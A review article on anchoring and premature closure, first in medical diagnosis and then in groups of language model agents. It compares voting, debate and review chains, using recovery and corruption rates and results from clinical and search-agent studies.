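# Anchoring and premature closure in groups of language model agents

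## What anchoring and premature closure are, and how agents are grouped

A language model agent is a language model that a developer has given a role, a memory of the conversation and sometimes tools, such as web search. Developers often have several agents work on one question, hoping that one will catch what another missed. Such a group is called an ensemble, a term that also covers several runs of a single model. An ensemble may recover from a wrong first answer, or settle on it and stop looking. Some researchers think discussion among agents corrects early mistakes, while others think it entrenches them. A third group thinks the gain comes from pooling separate answers and that discussion adds little.

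Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first hypothesis, number or piece of evidence one encounters. Premature closure means accepting a hypothesis before anyone has adequately tested it, and ending the search for alternatives or further evidence. Both terms are older than language models, and there is a long record in medicine of the harm these errors cause.

### A diagnosis that a whole team accepted

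*An elderly woman with 'heart failure'* (Mull, Reilly and Myers, 2015) describes a patient who came to an emergency department with a cough, weight loss and two months of worsening breathlessness. Her chest X-ray appeared to show congested lung vessels, and a blood marker that rises in heart failure was high. The emergency resident (a doctor in training) started treatment and handed her over to the night team as a case of heart failure. The night resident, who had six other admissions, passed her on with heart failure on the problem list and no alternative diagnosis.

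She did not improve. On the third day two junior residents read that the X-ray also showed faint, scattered opacities, and they suggested lung disease. The senior physician dismissed the idea, saying that heart failure is a clinical diagnosis, and the residents did not bring it up again. On the fourth day her old medication lists arrived, showing that for months she had been receiving infliximab, a drug that suppresses the immune system. A heart ultrasound, ordered on the first day and then lost in a cardiologist's queue, was normal, and a CT scan showed countless tiny nodules in her lungs. She had tuberculosis, and she died two weeks after treatment began.

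The anchor was the phrase "heart failure", which was passed on from the first handover and became every later doctor's starting point. Confirmation bias, the habit of seeking or favouring evidence that supports what one already believes, followed when the team relied on the blood marker and the X-ray and disregarded the weight loss and a cough that treatment did not relieve. Premature closure is easiest to see in the exchange with the junior residents, where the diagnosis was treated as settled even though they had offered an alternative and the decisive ultrasound had not yet been read.

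In practice these faults occur together. One way to tell them apart is by how a doctor handles a new test result. An anchored doctor who is still searching reads the result but revises their view too little. A doctor with confirmation bias interprets it as support for their diagnosis, or orders only tests likely to support it. A doctor who has reached premature closure doesn't order the test. Anchoring alone can therefore delay a diagnosis without making it wrong. In *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, interns reached the correct diagnosis in 57 sessions (85%), and anchoring was associated with a slower diagnosis.

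Premature closure can also follow a reasonable first guess. Newman-Toker (2013), in *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong*, discusses a man with headaches and masses in his brain, whose biopsy pointed to vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. That was a reasonable working diagnosis. He felt better on steroids, and his doctors took the improvement as confirmation, although steroids also relieve the swelling around a brain tumour. Repeated scans then showed the masses growing. Four months after he first fell ill, a second biopsy found glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. The word "provisional" had disappeared from the notes, and the pathologist's doubts had never properly reached the people treating him. Agents that pass one another short written answers can lose doubts in the same way.

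Papers on language models use these clinical terms slightly more broadly. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, define premature closure as "inappropriate commitment under uncertainty", which covers any answer given when it would have been safer to ask, abstain or refer the case. Models also show premature closure in the original clinical sense. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), a model diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia without requesting any laboratory tests, and missed an acute leukaemia.

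### How much error comes from closing early

In *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005) collected 100 errors by internists from autopsies, hospital quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety of the cases involved injury, and 33 patients died. The researchers reviewed the records, interviewed the doctors where they could, and listed every contributing factor. Seven cases were nobody's fault. The other 93 yielded 548 factors, about six per case. Cognitive factors contributed to 74% of the errors and system factors, such as poor communication or inefficient procedures, to 65%, so many errors had both. Premature closure was the most common single cause. Faulty knowledge was uncommon, which suggests that most of these doctors knew enough to get the diagnosis right but stopped before they reached it.

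*Diagnostic errors by medical students* (Braun, Zwaan and colleagues, 2017) gives some reason to doubt that last inference. Braun and colleagues gave 88 students eight computer-based cases each and sorted the 304 wrong diagnoses using a version of Graber's categories. Premature closure accounted for only 10%, weak diagnostic skills (such as misreading an electrocardiogram) for 24%, and gaps in knowledge for 16%. Students know less than internists, so some of the difference is expected. But Braun and colleagues could see which screens each student had opened and read the student's own reasons. They suggest that reviewers using the older records may have attributed errors to premature closure when the cause was a gap in knowledge that the records didn't show. A person who never thinks of the right disease will also stop early. The distinction matters in practice for agents, because searching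 memory further does little for a model that lacks the relevant fact.

The labels also overlap. Watari, Tokuda and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan*, asked 130 physicians to analyse the diagnostic error they remembered most vividly. 60.0% reported anchoring and 58.5% reported premature closure, and they attributed each error to about three different biases on average. The physicians were recalling memorable errors, and a doctor who already knows the outcome can usually find the point where the search should have continued.

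### What a misleading detail does to the reader

An experiment by Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, avoids most of that hindsight. They gave 58 fourth-year medical students 12 written cases based on real patients. Each case had one version without a misleading finding, one with it at the beginning and one with it at the end. The misleading finding was a true but irrelevant detail that strongly suggested another disease. For example, a man with cirrhosis of the liver had undergone surgery for prostate cancer five years before, which suggests that the cancer has returned.

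Each student saw every case once, in a randomly assigned version, with four cases per condition. The history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and the software timed each screen. Two experts scored each final diagnosis as right (1), partly right (0.5) or wrong (0), and recorded whether each wrong diagnosis was the one the distraction suggested.

| Misleading finding | Mean accuracy | Errors matching the distraction | Seconds per word |
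|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.490 |
| At the beginning | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.436 |
| At the end | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.463 |

The study's main purpose was to measure reading times, which should rise if a false lead makes the reader weigh two diagnoses and fall if the reader simply accepts it. When the misleading finding came at the beginning, students read about 11% faster than with no distraction, and reading time fell most in the physical examination, directly after the history. When the finding came at the end, the overall change in speed was not statistically significant. The difference in accuracy between early and late placement was not significant either, and the late detail produced nearly as many matching errors as the early one. A detail can evidently mislead readers without making them read less, although readers have little text left to skip by the end of a case.

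Accuracy was poor even without a distraction, so the students were working at the limit of their ability. They were instructed to imagine a busy emergency room, work as quickly as possible and bear in mind that the first impression is often correct. Al Essa and colleagues accept that these instructions may have amplified the effect. Faster reading also suggests premature closure but does not prove it. They concede that confirmation bias could produce the same reading times if students kept reading only to check a diagnosis they had already chosen.

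Al Essa and colleagues reject the view, held by many authors, that premature closure is a cognitive bias. They regard it as a consequence of a doctor's confidence in an early, biased hypothesis: "The biasing information is the culprit, not premature closure." Mull and colleagues similarly describe anchoring and other biases as leading to closure. If that is right, general advice to keep an open mind doesn't address the cause, and it would be better to control what a person or an agent reads before committing to an answer.

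### Four ways to group agents

The common arrangements differ in whether agents see one another's answers. In an independent vote, every agent answers the question without seeing the others' answers, and a program returns the most frequent answer. This is the standard form of independent pooling, which means combining answers that agents gave separately. One agent's early mistake cannot spread to the rest, but several agents may still make the same mistake separately. If they do so more often than expected by chance, their errors are correlated.

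The word "independent" can mislead in this literature. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) use it for an arrangement in which the agents don't vote and an aggregator joins their outputs together without comparing them. Poor results for this arrangement are therefore not evidence against voting.

*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) studies multi-agent debate among three copies of one model. The agents first answer separately, and the answer that most of them give is the initial majority. Each agent then reads all the current answers and may revise its own. After three such rounds, the majority answer becomes the group's answer. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and Marco, 2026) surveys the field and finds that most designs are similar, with every agent reading the others' responses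 in full and a vote at the end. It attributes this uniformity to convention, since few researchers had compared the alternatives.

Designers also have to decide when a debate ends. Some fix the number of rounds, while the debate in *Collective Bias Mitigation via Model Routing and Collaboration* (2026) runs until more than half of the models agree. Such a rule ends the debate even if no model has tested the answer, so it comes close to building premature closure into the procedure.

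In a panel with a supervisor, the other agents communicate only through that supervisor. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026) describes a typical case, in which three specialists, for mathematics, science and code, work on the question in parallel. An orchestrator reads their work and sends feedback to all of them, and they try again. In the last round (by default the second), the orchestrator writes the final answer. If the orchestrator fixes on an answer early, its feedback can spread that answer to the whole panel. But it is also well placed to notice a dissenting argument that a vote count would leave out.

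In the remaining arrangement, one agent drafts an answer, a reviewer looks for errors in it, and the first agent or a third one revises it. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* describes a chain of four agents: a planner, a solver, a critic, and a judge that gives the final answer. Within a round, each agent after the planner reads only what the previous agent wrote. A reviewer in such a chain sees the draft before working out its own answer, much as the night resident saw the label "heart failure" before seeing the patient.

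Debates, supervised panels and review chains are all forms of discussion in a broad sense, because agents receive one another's answers, directly or through a supervisor, and may revise their own. A fair comparison between discussion and voting starts both from the same first answers and separates the effect of discussion from the effect of reconsidering alone. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) starts with three agents' first answers and compares three ways of reaching a group decision: an immediate vote, a vote after debate, and, as a control, a vote after each agent reconsiders alone for as many rounds as the debate lasted.

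### When the repairs outnumber the damage

Any of these forms of discussion can turn wrong answers into right ones and right answers into wrong ones. Let p be the share of questions on which the group starts with the right answer. The recovery rate r is the share of wrong starting answers that end right, and the corruption rate c is the share of right starting answers that end wrong. Then

final accuracy = p(1 − c) + (1 − p)r

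where p(1 − c) counts the right answers that survive and (1 − p)r the wrong ones that the group repairs. Subtracting the starting accuracy p leaves a change of (1 − p)r − pc. Discussion helps only if (1 − p)r is greater than pc, or, rearranged, if p is below r/(r + c).

Suppose that a group repairs 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones. That sounds like a good bargain, and for weak agents it is. Over 100 questions:

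| Starting accuracy | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.4 | 4 of 40 | 18 of 60 | 0.54 |
| p = 0.9 | 9 of 90 | 3 of 10 | 0.84 |

The weak group gains 14 points and the strong group loses 6, even though both have the same recovery and corruption rates. The strong group loses accuracy because it starts with far more right answers than wrong ones, so more answers can be corrupted than recovered. The break-even starting accuracy here is 0.3/0.4, or 75%. A group that starts at 90% would need a recovery rate nine times its corruption rate to stay level.

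The same calculation appeared earlier in work on single models. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked models to answer a question and then reconsider. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the small model Llama3-8B-Instruct changed 8.3% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 44.9% of its wrong answers, so its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger model, changed only 3.2% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still fell from 93.6% to 92.1%, because it had more right answers to lose and corrected only 23.9% of its wrong ones.

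Li and colleagues report a case of debate near the break-even point. Three copies of the model GLM-4.6 debated 200 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. The initial majority was right on 152. Debate overturned 6 of those answers and corrected 5 of the other 48, for a corruption rate of 3.9% and a recovery rate of 10.4%. These rates put the break-even point at about 73%, just below the panel's initial accuracy of 76.0%. Accuracy after debate was 75.5%, so looking only at final accuracy would miss the 11 answers that switched between right and wrong.

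In this example, p refers to the initial majority, not a single agent. The formula works for either, but comparing a debate with a single agent attributes the vote's contribution to the discussion.

The rates r and c should not be treated as fixed properties of a model, because they probably vary with how many peers are right. A lone dissenter facing unanimous peers is in a different position from a member of a divided group, and conformity, which means adopting an answer because others hold it, would make the rates depend on that number. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) derives the break-even condition for repeated rounds by assuming that both rates stay constant. Under that assumption, further rounds move every group towards the break-even point. With the rates in the table, the strong group would go from 90% to 84% and then to about 80%, while the weak group would go from 40% to 54%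 and then to 62%.

The rates also change with the strength of the agents. When Li and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of the model gpt-oss-20b from low to medium, the corruption rate fell from 3.1% to 2.2% and the recovery rate from 16.0% to 12.2%, excluding ties. A stronger model abandons fewer correct answers, and its remaining errors are probably harder to correct. The break-even point rose only from about 84% to 85%. The model's initial accuracy was below that point at both settings (69.2% at low effort and 74.6% at medium), so debate helped in both cases, though part of the gain came from ties that the discussion broke.

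*When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026), a study of agents that clean up data tables, calculates the recovery and corruption rates for a drafter and a reviewer from two quantities. These are the reviewer's accuracy in judging whether an item is right and the drafter's chance of fixing an item once the reviewer has correctly flagged it. The recovery rate is the product of the two, and the corruption rate is the reviewer's error rate. If the reviewer judges 90% of items correctly and the drafter fixes half of the errors correctly flagged, review does harm once the drafter's initial answers are right more than about 82% of the time. The condition for harm matched the direction of the effect in all nine kinds of task in the study. This check is less strict than it sounds, because for the task with the largest gain the reviewer's accuracy was entered only as "high".

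Kim and colleagues offer a simpler rule than the formula above. Across 260 configurations on tasks such as web research, software repair and planning, they found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent scored above about 45%. They attribute this to coordination using up part of a fixed computation budget, which the formula leaves out. The 45% threshold does not apply to debates on multiple-choice questions, where the gpt-oss-20b panels began far above it and still improved.

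## How firmly single models hold to a first hypothesis

To judge whether working in a group helps models correct a first answer, we need to know how often a single model corrects its own. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* provides the fullest measurement, using a test called OncoRounds that consists of 20 difficult blood-cancer cases. The doctors who built the test wrote the cases themselves to reduce the chance that a model had already been trained on them.

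### Three rounds of blood-cancer diagnosis

Each case has three rounds. The first is an outpatient visit, the second covers scans and biopsies in hospital, and in the third, genetic results and the full treatment history become available. In each round, a model reads a short scenario and may request one piece of clinical data per turn. When it stops asking, it gives a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan. Five copies of GPT-5 Mini grade each part as right, partly right or wrong, and the majority decides. The 32 models averaged 56.3% overall, with scores ranging from 40.2% for Llama 3.3 70B to 68.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

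The researchers looked for anchoring by comparing the first and last diagnoses in 630 pairings of a model with a case. They counted partly right diagnoses as wrong.

| First diagnosis | Right at the end | Wrong or partly right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Right (307) | 151 (49.2%) | 156 (50.8%) |
| Wrong or partly right (323) | 111 (34.4%) | 212 (65.6%) |

The researchers write that wrong diagnoses persisted at "nearly twice the rate" of right ones and infer that early errors are far harder to recover from. By their own counts, however, the ratio is only 1.3 (65.6% against 49.2%).

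Even that ratio is hard to interpret, because the right answer changes from round to round. In one case, models correctly named myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disorder that can turn into leukaemia, in the first round. By the last round the patient had acute myeloid leukaemia, and the models correctly changed their diagnosis but missed full marks because they left out parts of the formal classification, such as the complex chromosome changes. Of 29 right first diagnoses in this case, 26 count as having deteriorated. The 50.8% therefore differs from the corruption rates measured in debates, where a group abandons a right answer to an unchanged question. Most of the deteriorated diagnoses ended partly right, usually because the model named the right disease but missed the subtype.

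The 65.6% figure should be read with the same caution. Of the 323 first diagnoses that fell short, 216 were partly right and 107 were wrong outright. Outright errors fell to 42 in the second round and then rose to 73 in the last. The researchers conclude that models anchored on an initial level of detail rather than on the wrong disease. The counts fit that conclusion, but they also fit the possibility that the models didn't know the classification.

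The models' requests for data are better evidence of early stopping. Models made an average of 7.5 requests in the first round, 4.2 in the second and 1.8 in the third. The drop between the first two rounds means little, since models obtained about 57% of the available data in both. In the third round they obtained 25.7%, just when the genetic results that guide treatment had become available. Stopping without requesting those results is premature closure in the clinical sense, and it leaves a model little chance of naming the subtype. Models that obtained more of the data were also more accurate overall (a correlation of 0.69). But more capable models may both request more data and interpret it better, so the correlation does not prove that extra requests would make a weak model more accurate.

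Individual models differed widely from the averages. Claude Opus 4.5 began with six diagnoses that were wrong or partly right and corrected all six, and Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight. Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14 and abandoned five of the six it had right. With counts this small, a model with a true correction rate of 60% would correct six out of six about one time in 20, and among 32 models some will look better than they are. Still, luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap between six of six and one of 14. An ensemble built on Claude Opus 4.5 would have had no initial errors left to correct in these cases, although it could still have changed right answers to wrong ones.

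The models' written reasoning showed few signs of these problems. Claude Opus 4.6 graded 1,008 samples from the 17 models that revealed their full reasoning, using a checklist designed for doctors' admission notes. It rated 91.1% as high quality and marked a bias or other reasoning error in only 8.8%. Apparently, each diagnosis followed well enough from the data the model had collected, but the model had not requested other data it needed. A second agent that reviews only the reasoning could easily miss that omission.

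### When the first search result decides the answer

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) reduced the role of background knowledge by using small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 short documents. In one world, the agent must find out who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents support the right answer, Ines Ashdown; two support Maren Morrow; and 15 support neither. The first page of search results always contains one document supporting each name and one neutral document, and Xiao and Yu changed only which name came first. The agent could make three tool calls in total, to search or open documents, before it had to answer.

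They measured anchoring as the increase in how often an agent adopted the wrong name when the document supporting it came first. For comparison, they also put all five relevant documents in the prompt in full, with one side or the other first. In a separate experiment, described below, a user suggested a wrong answer before the search began. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

| Model | Order effect while searching | Order effect with all evidence at once | Searches ending without a choice | Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion |
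|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 64% | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 67% | −1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 14% | −2.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 3% | −2.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.6 (uncertain) | 0.0 | 27% | no reliable result |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 41% | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 8% | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 53% | 34.0 |
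| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 89% | 21.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 21% | 21.5 |

When agents searched for evidence, the order in which they saw it shifted answers by 7.6 to 66 points in nine models. For Claude Fable 5, missing responses left even the direction of the effect uncertain. When all the evidence was in the prompt, Xiao and Yu detected an order effect only in Qwen3-Next.

This suggests that much of the anchoring in agents comes from the way they gather evidence. A model with the complete file can weigh the first document against all the others. When an agent has to search, the first document can also influence which one it opens next and when it stops, so a slight early preference for one hypothesis can determine what evidence the agent sees.

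However, Xiao and Yu acknowledge that the two conditions differ in more than order. An agent that searches once and opens the document for each name has used its three calls. It then has one source on each side and no good reason to prefer either, whereas the full file contains three sources against two. Some of the order effect may therefore come from how agents break ties. Several models often recognised the tie and declined to choose. GLM-5 did so in 89% of its searches, so it could rarely adopt a wrong answer in either order. Its low figure doesn't show that it resists anchoring when it does choose.

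Records of which documents each agent opened help to separate anchoring from premature closure. When the wrong name came first, Claude Opus 5 opened the document supporting the right name in 58 trials and never adopted the wrong name in any of them. It left that document unopened in the other 142 trials and adopted the wrong name in 43% of them, so its errors came from stopping too soon. MiniMax M2.5 opened that document in 181 trials and still adopted the wrong name in 66% of them, which resembles anchoring, where new evidence is read but leads to too little revision. The agents chose which documents to open, so these comparisons are only descriptive. But they suggest that a second agent that supplies the missing document would help Claude Opus 5 far more than MiniMax M2.5.

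Two studies of older models also suggest that gathering evidence is the weak stage. Both converted written questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, into simulated consultations. In *AgentClinic*, the model had to collect the information itself, and accuracy could drop to below a tenth of its original level. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026), the simulated patient volunteered a detailed case at the start, including test findings, and accuracy stayed within about six points of the written exam. Conversation alone evidently reduced accuracy only slightly, and having to decide what to ask probably accounts for much of the difference between the studies.

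### Hypotheses that come from someone else

An agent in an ensemble often receives its first hypothesis from another agent. In the nearest equivalent in Xiao and Yu's experiments, a user names a wrong answer, admits to being unsure and asks the agent to check. Accuracy fell by more than 40 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, with no detectable loss for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Luna did check the answer, but it tended to repeat the suggested name in its queries, so the keyword search returned documents containing that name. The share of trials in which its results included opposing documents was 55.5 percentage points lower than when the user suggested nothing.

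Xiao and Yu also told agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis. Accuracy rose by 23 points for Qwen3-Next and 30.1 points for GLM-5. MiniMax M2.5 opened opposing documents more often but misjudged the counter-evidence, and its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

Agents may inherit unfinished work as well as hypotheses. Xiao and Yu gave agents a record of ten unsuccessful search steps, then counted how often they switched to a productive line of search. Qwen3-Next switched in every trial when it had no record, in 87% after ten neutral steps of similar length, and in 23.5% after ten dead-end steps. Compared with the neutral record, the dead-end record reduced switching by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points in seven other models and made no difference in MiniMax M2.5. Describing the work as a previous assistant's notes instead of the agent's own had no detectable effect in any model.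 Handing a case to a new agent may therefore help little if the new agent also receives the old notes.

The patient in Zuo and colleagues' main experiment is more insistent than Xiao and Yu's user. For each of 1,273 exam cases, they had a model play a patient who had settled on a plausible wrong diagnosis. The patient mentioned the contrary facts but played them down, and held to the diagnosis through three rounds of conversation. The model under test then chose among four options. Accuracy fell by 7 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Pro (from 72.8% to 65.8%), 8.5 points for GPT-4o and 39 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which ended at 25%, no better than guessing. The share of errors that matched the patient's belief ranged from 46.7% to 81.0%, compared with the third expected if errors had been spread evenly across the three wrong options.

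Zuo and colleagues describe this as a stress test, because most real patients are less fixed in their views. The models also date from 2024. One of them, o1-mini, which works through a problem in steps before answering, fell only from 87.2% to 85.1%.

They then asked o1-mini to make the final diagnosis from consultations that the other six models had conducted with the same insistent patient. Accuracy rose for five of the six, and Zuo and colleagues calculate that this recovered roughly 90% to 140% of the loss. That figure overstates the benefit, because o1-mini is a better diagnostician and raised accuracy with unbiased patients too. Comparing o1-mini with itself is more informative. The patient's bias lowered its accuracy by about 2 points when it conducted the consultation itself, and by 5.5 to 14.8 points when it read a transcript of another model's consultation. With GPT-4o's transcripts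 it scored 72.8%, slightly below GPT-4o's own 73.8%. Zuo and colleagues suggest that the weaker models had reinforced the patient's story while taking the history, and a strong model that joins late has only that history to work with.

Scores can also act as anchors. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that when models grade other work, earlier scores make their judgments less independent.

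### Whether newer models anchor less

There is some evidence that newer models resist irrelevant numbers better. In a pricing exercise, *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* reports an anchoring index of 13.1% for GPT-4o, 5.7% for its successor GPT-4.5, and no anchoring in the other models. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, found that anchoring is common in language models and that reasoning can reduce it somewhat.

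Evidence is mixed on whether newer or stronger models better resist a user's suggestions. The newer Claude models resisted the wrong guess in Xiao and Yu's test and the older, smaller Haiku 4.5 did not, but GPT-5.6 Sol, the stronger of the two OpenAI models, lost 42 points. Newer models are also not clearly less affected by the order of search results. Claude Opus 5 had a larger order effect than Haiku 4.5 (26.0 points against 21.3), perhaps partly because it almost always committed to an answer, while Haiku 4.5 declined to do so in 64% of searches.

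On medical tests, newer models have improved more in overall scores than in keeping several diagnoses open. In OncoRounds, models released later tended to have higher overall accuracy (a correlation of 0.51), but every model did worst at listing alternative diagnoses. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, found the same weakness in 21 models tested on 29 published teaching cases. Newer releases generally scored higher, yet models often failed more than 80% of the questions that asked for possible diagnoses. Rao and colleagues conclude that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers", and that this persists across generations. Their scoring supports a weaker claim, because an answer failed unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. A model that left out one of several diagnoses therefore failed, as did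 a model that named only one. They also left optional reasoning settings off, which may understate what the newer models can do.

For the most recent models, the evidence is indirect and comes from ordinary work. The research group Epoch AI gives models some of its own regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standard it expects of staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models scored 65% on average in October 2026. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested met the staff standard. These grades measure the overall quality of the work, not how often a model kept a wrong first idea.

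## The case that discussion corrects early mistakes

Single models often stop before requesting the decisive test, or give too much weight to the first document they open. Supporters of discussion think a second agent can correct both mistakes by asking for the missing test or pointing out the finding that doesn't fit. They also expect discussion to do better than a vote, because the group can adopt a right answer that only one agent holds, or reach one that no agent began with.

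### How a discussion could repair a mistake

*Collaboration during the diagnostic decision-making process* (Kämmer, Ernst and colleagues, 2023) lists the advantages that psychologists have proposed for teams making a diagnosis. Members know different things, so a team has more knowledge than any one person. This may lead the team to test more hypotheses, which guards against premature closure. Members can also correct one another's errors, and explaining a thought aloud can remind the speaker of something they already knew.

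One of these ideas is precise enough to calculate. Psychologists call it "truth wins": once one member proposes the right answer and demonstrates that it is right, the others adopt it. The group then fails only if every member would have failed alone. If each member finds the answer with probability p, and their errors are independent, a group of n members succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

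If three agents are each right 40% of the time and their errors are independent, at least one of them is right 78% of the time. A group that adopted the right answer whenever a member had it would therefore succeed 78% of the time, while a majority vote would succeed only 35% of the time because it needs two members to be right. This gap is the best argument for letting agents talk. It shrinks when members fail on the same questions, and discussion can close it only if the member who is right can show the others why. That is easier with a sum, which anyone can check line by line, than with a diagnosis, which usually rests on evidence that two competent people may weigh differently.

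Copies of one model share the same training, so they bring less variety than people do. They may still recall different facts when a developer gives them different roles. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes an experiment in which Llama-3.1-70B played between one and seven medical specialists on 200 cases. Going from one specialist to three raised precision (the share of proposed diagnoses that were right) from 62.4% to 67.5%, and recall (the share of true diagnoses that the panel found) from 70.8% to 74.3%. Adding more specialists did not improve results further, probably because they repeated viewpoints the panel already had. This is one reason some researchers build diagnostic teams from different developers' models.

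Supporters of discussion also expect flaws to be easier to see in someone else's argument than in one's own. The little evidence on agents so far is discouraging. Xiao and Yu gave agents a record of failed searches and found that they were no more likely to change course when the record was described as another assistant's work. Assigning roles looks more promising. Rao and colleagues found that models often fail to list every plausible diagnosis. An agent whose only job is to propose alternatives will at least give the others some to consider.

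### Pairs of medical students

Two experiments with medical students show how much of this happens when people work together. In the first, which Kämmer and colleagues summarise, Hautz and colleagues (2015) gave 88 fourth-year students six simulated patients with shortness of breath. The students worked alone or in pairs and could get up to 30 pieces of information, such as a pulse rate, a chest X-ray or a recording of heart sounds.

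Students working alone diagnosed 50% of the patients correctly, and pairs diagnosed 68%. Two students might do better than one even if they never spoke, so the researchers also constructed "nominal pairs" from students who had worked alone. These pairs diagnosed 57% correctly, so about 11 percentage points of the improvement came from working together. The real pairs didn't order more tests or more relevant ones, so their gain came from interpreting the evidence, whereas the models described earlier did worst at collecting it.

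Kämmer and colleagues then studied the later stages separately, with 39 students working alone and 70 working in pairs. In one task, the students described and interpreted 17 test results, including X-rays and electrocardiograms. In the other, they diagnosed eight cases in which the test results came with an interpretation. Answers scored 1 if right, 0.5 if partly right and 0 if wrong.

| Task | Students alone | Real pairs | More knowledgeable of two students | Better answer of two students |
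|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting test results | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Making the diagnosis | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.64 |

The last two columns come from a simulation of all 741 possible pairs among the students who had worked alone. One uses the answers of whichever student had scored higher on an earlier knowledge test. The other uses the better of the two students' answers on each item, which gives the score a pair would get if it always settled on the better answer.

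Pairs scored about 5 points higher than individuals after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 1 to 9), or about as well as their more knowledgeable member would have alone. On the diagnosis itself, they gained 6 of the 21 points predicted by "truth wins", the rule that a pair answers correctly whenever either member would have alone. Many right answers that one student would have found alone must therefore have gone unspoken or failed to persuade the partner. The conditions were favourable, since the partners were equals and had no time limit.

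### The first debates between language models

Du and colleagues brought the idea to language models in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), the origin of most later debate designs. Copies of one model answered separately, then read one another's answers and reasoning and revised their own over several rounds.

In experiments by Du and colleagues on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, a single agent answered 63.9% of questions correctly and a debating group answered 71.1%. When a single agent reflected on its own answer, its accuracy fell to 57.7%. Reading other agents' answers evidently helped the model in a way that rereading its own did not. In some groups, every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still ended with the right one, which a vote on their initial answers could not have produced. In other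 groups, the agents confidently agreed on a wrong answer.

The gain of about 7 points over a single agent includes any improvement that a vote among the same agents would have produced. The models also dated from 2023 and made many mistakes that debate could correct. Three years later, Li and colleagues found that debate made almost no difference to the accuracy of panels of the stronger GLM-4.6.

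### Sixteen patients whose doctors were wrong

In *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations*, Ke, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested discussion among agents on cases where a first impression had misled real doctors. They searched a database of medical papers for case reports of misdiagnoses attributed to cognitive bias, and chose 15 of the 37 that met their criteria. One was the elderly woman whose doctors mistook tuberculosis for heart failure. The published reports might have been in the training data of their model, GPT-4 Turbo, so they added an unpublished case from a critical care doctor's experience. The agents read only what the doctors had known up to the first diagnosis, with written descriptions in place of images.

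Every team included two residents and a recorder. The first resident gave the initial diagnosis and, after the discussion, the final one. The second acted as devil's advocate, looking for inconsistencies and arguing for other diagnoses, and the recorder summarised the findings. One design used only these three, a second added a specialist, and a third added a senior doctor told to look for cognitive biases and keep the discussion from closing too early. Ke and colleagues ran each case five times with each design. For comparison, three doctors with at least five years' experience read the same 16 cases.

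| Who made the diagnosis | First diagnosis right | Right diagnosis among the final choices |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents | 0 of 80 | 51 of 80 (64%) |
| Four agents, with a specialist | 0 of 80 | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| Four agents, with a senior doctor | 0 of 80 | 61 of 80 (76%) |
| Human doctors | 13 of 48 (27%) | 23 of 48 (48%) |

One case shows discussion at its best. A young woman had sudden, sharp chest pain, and the case text said her chest X-ray showed no acute abnormality. The first resident diagnosed a clot in the lung. After discussion, the team with the senior doctor reached the correct diagnosis, a collapsed lung, in all five runs, even though this meant doubting the X-ray report.

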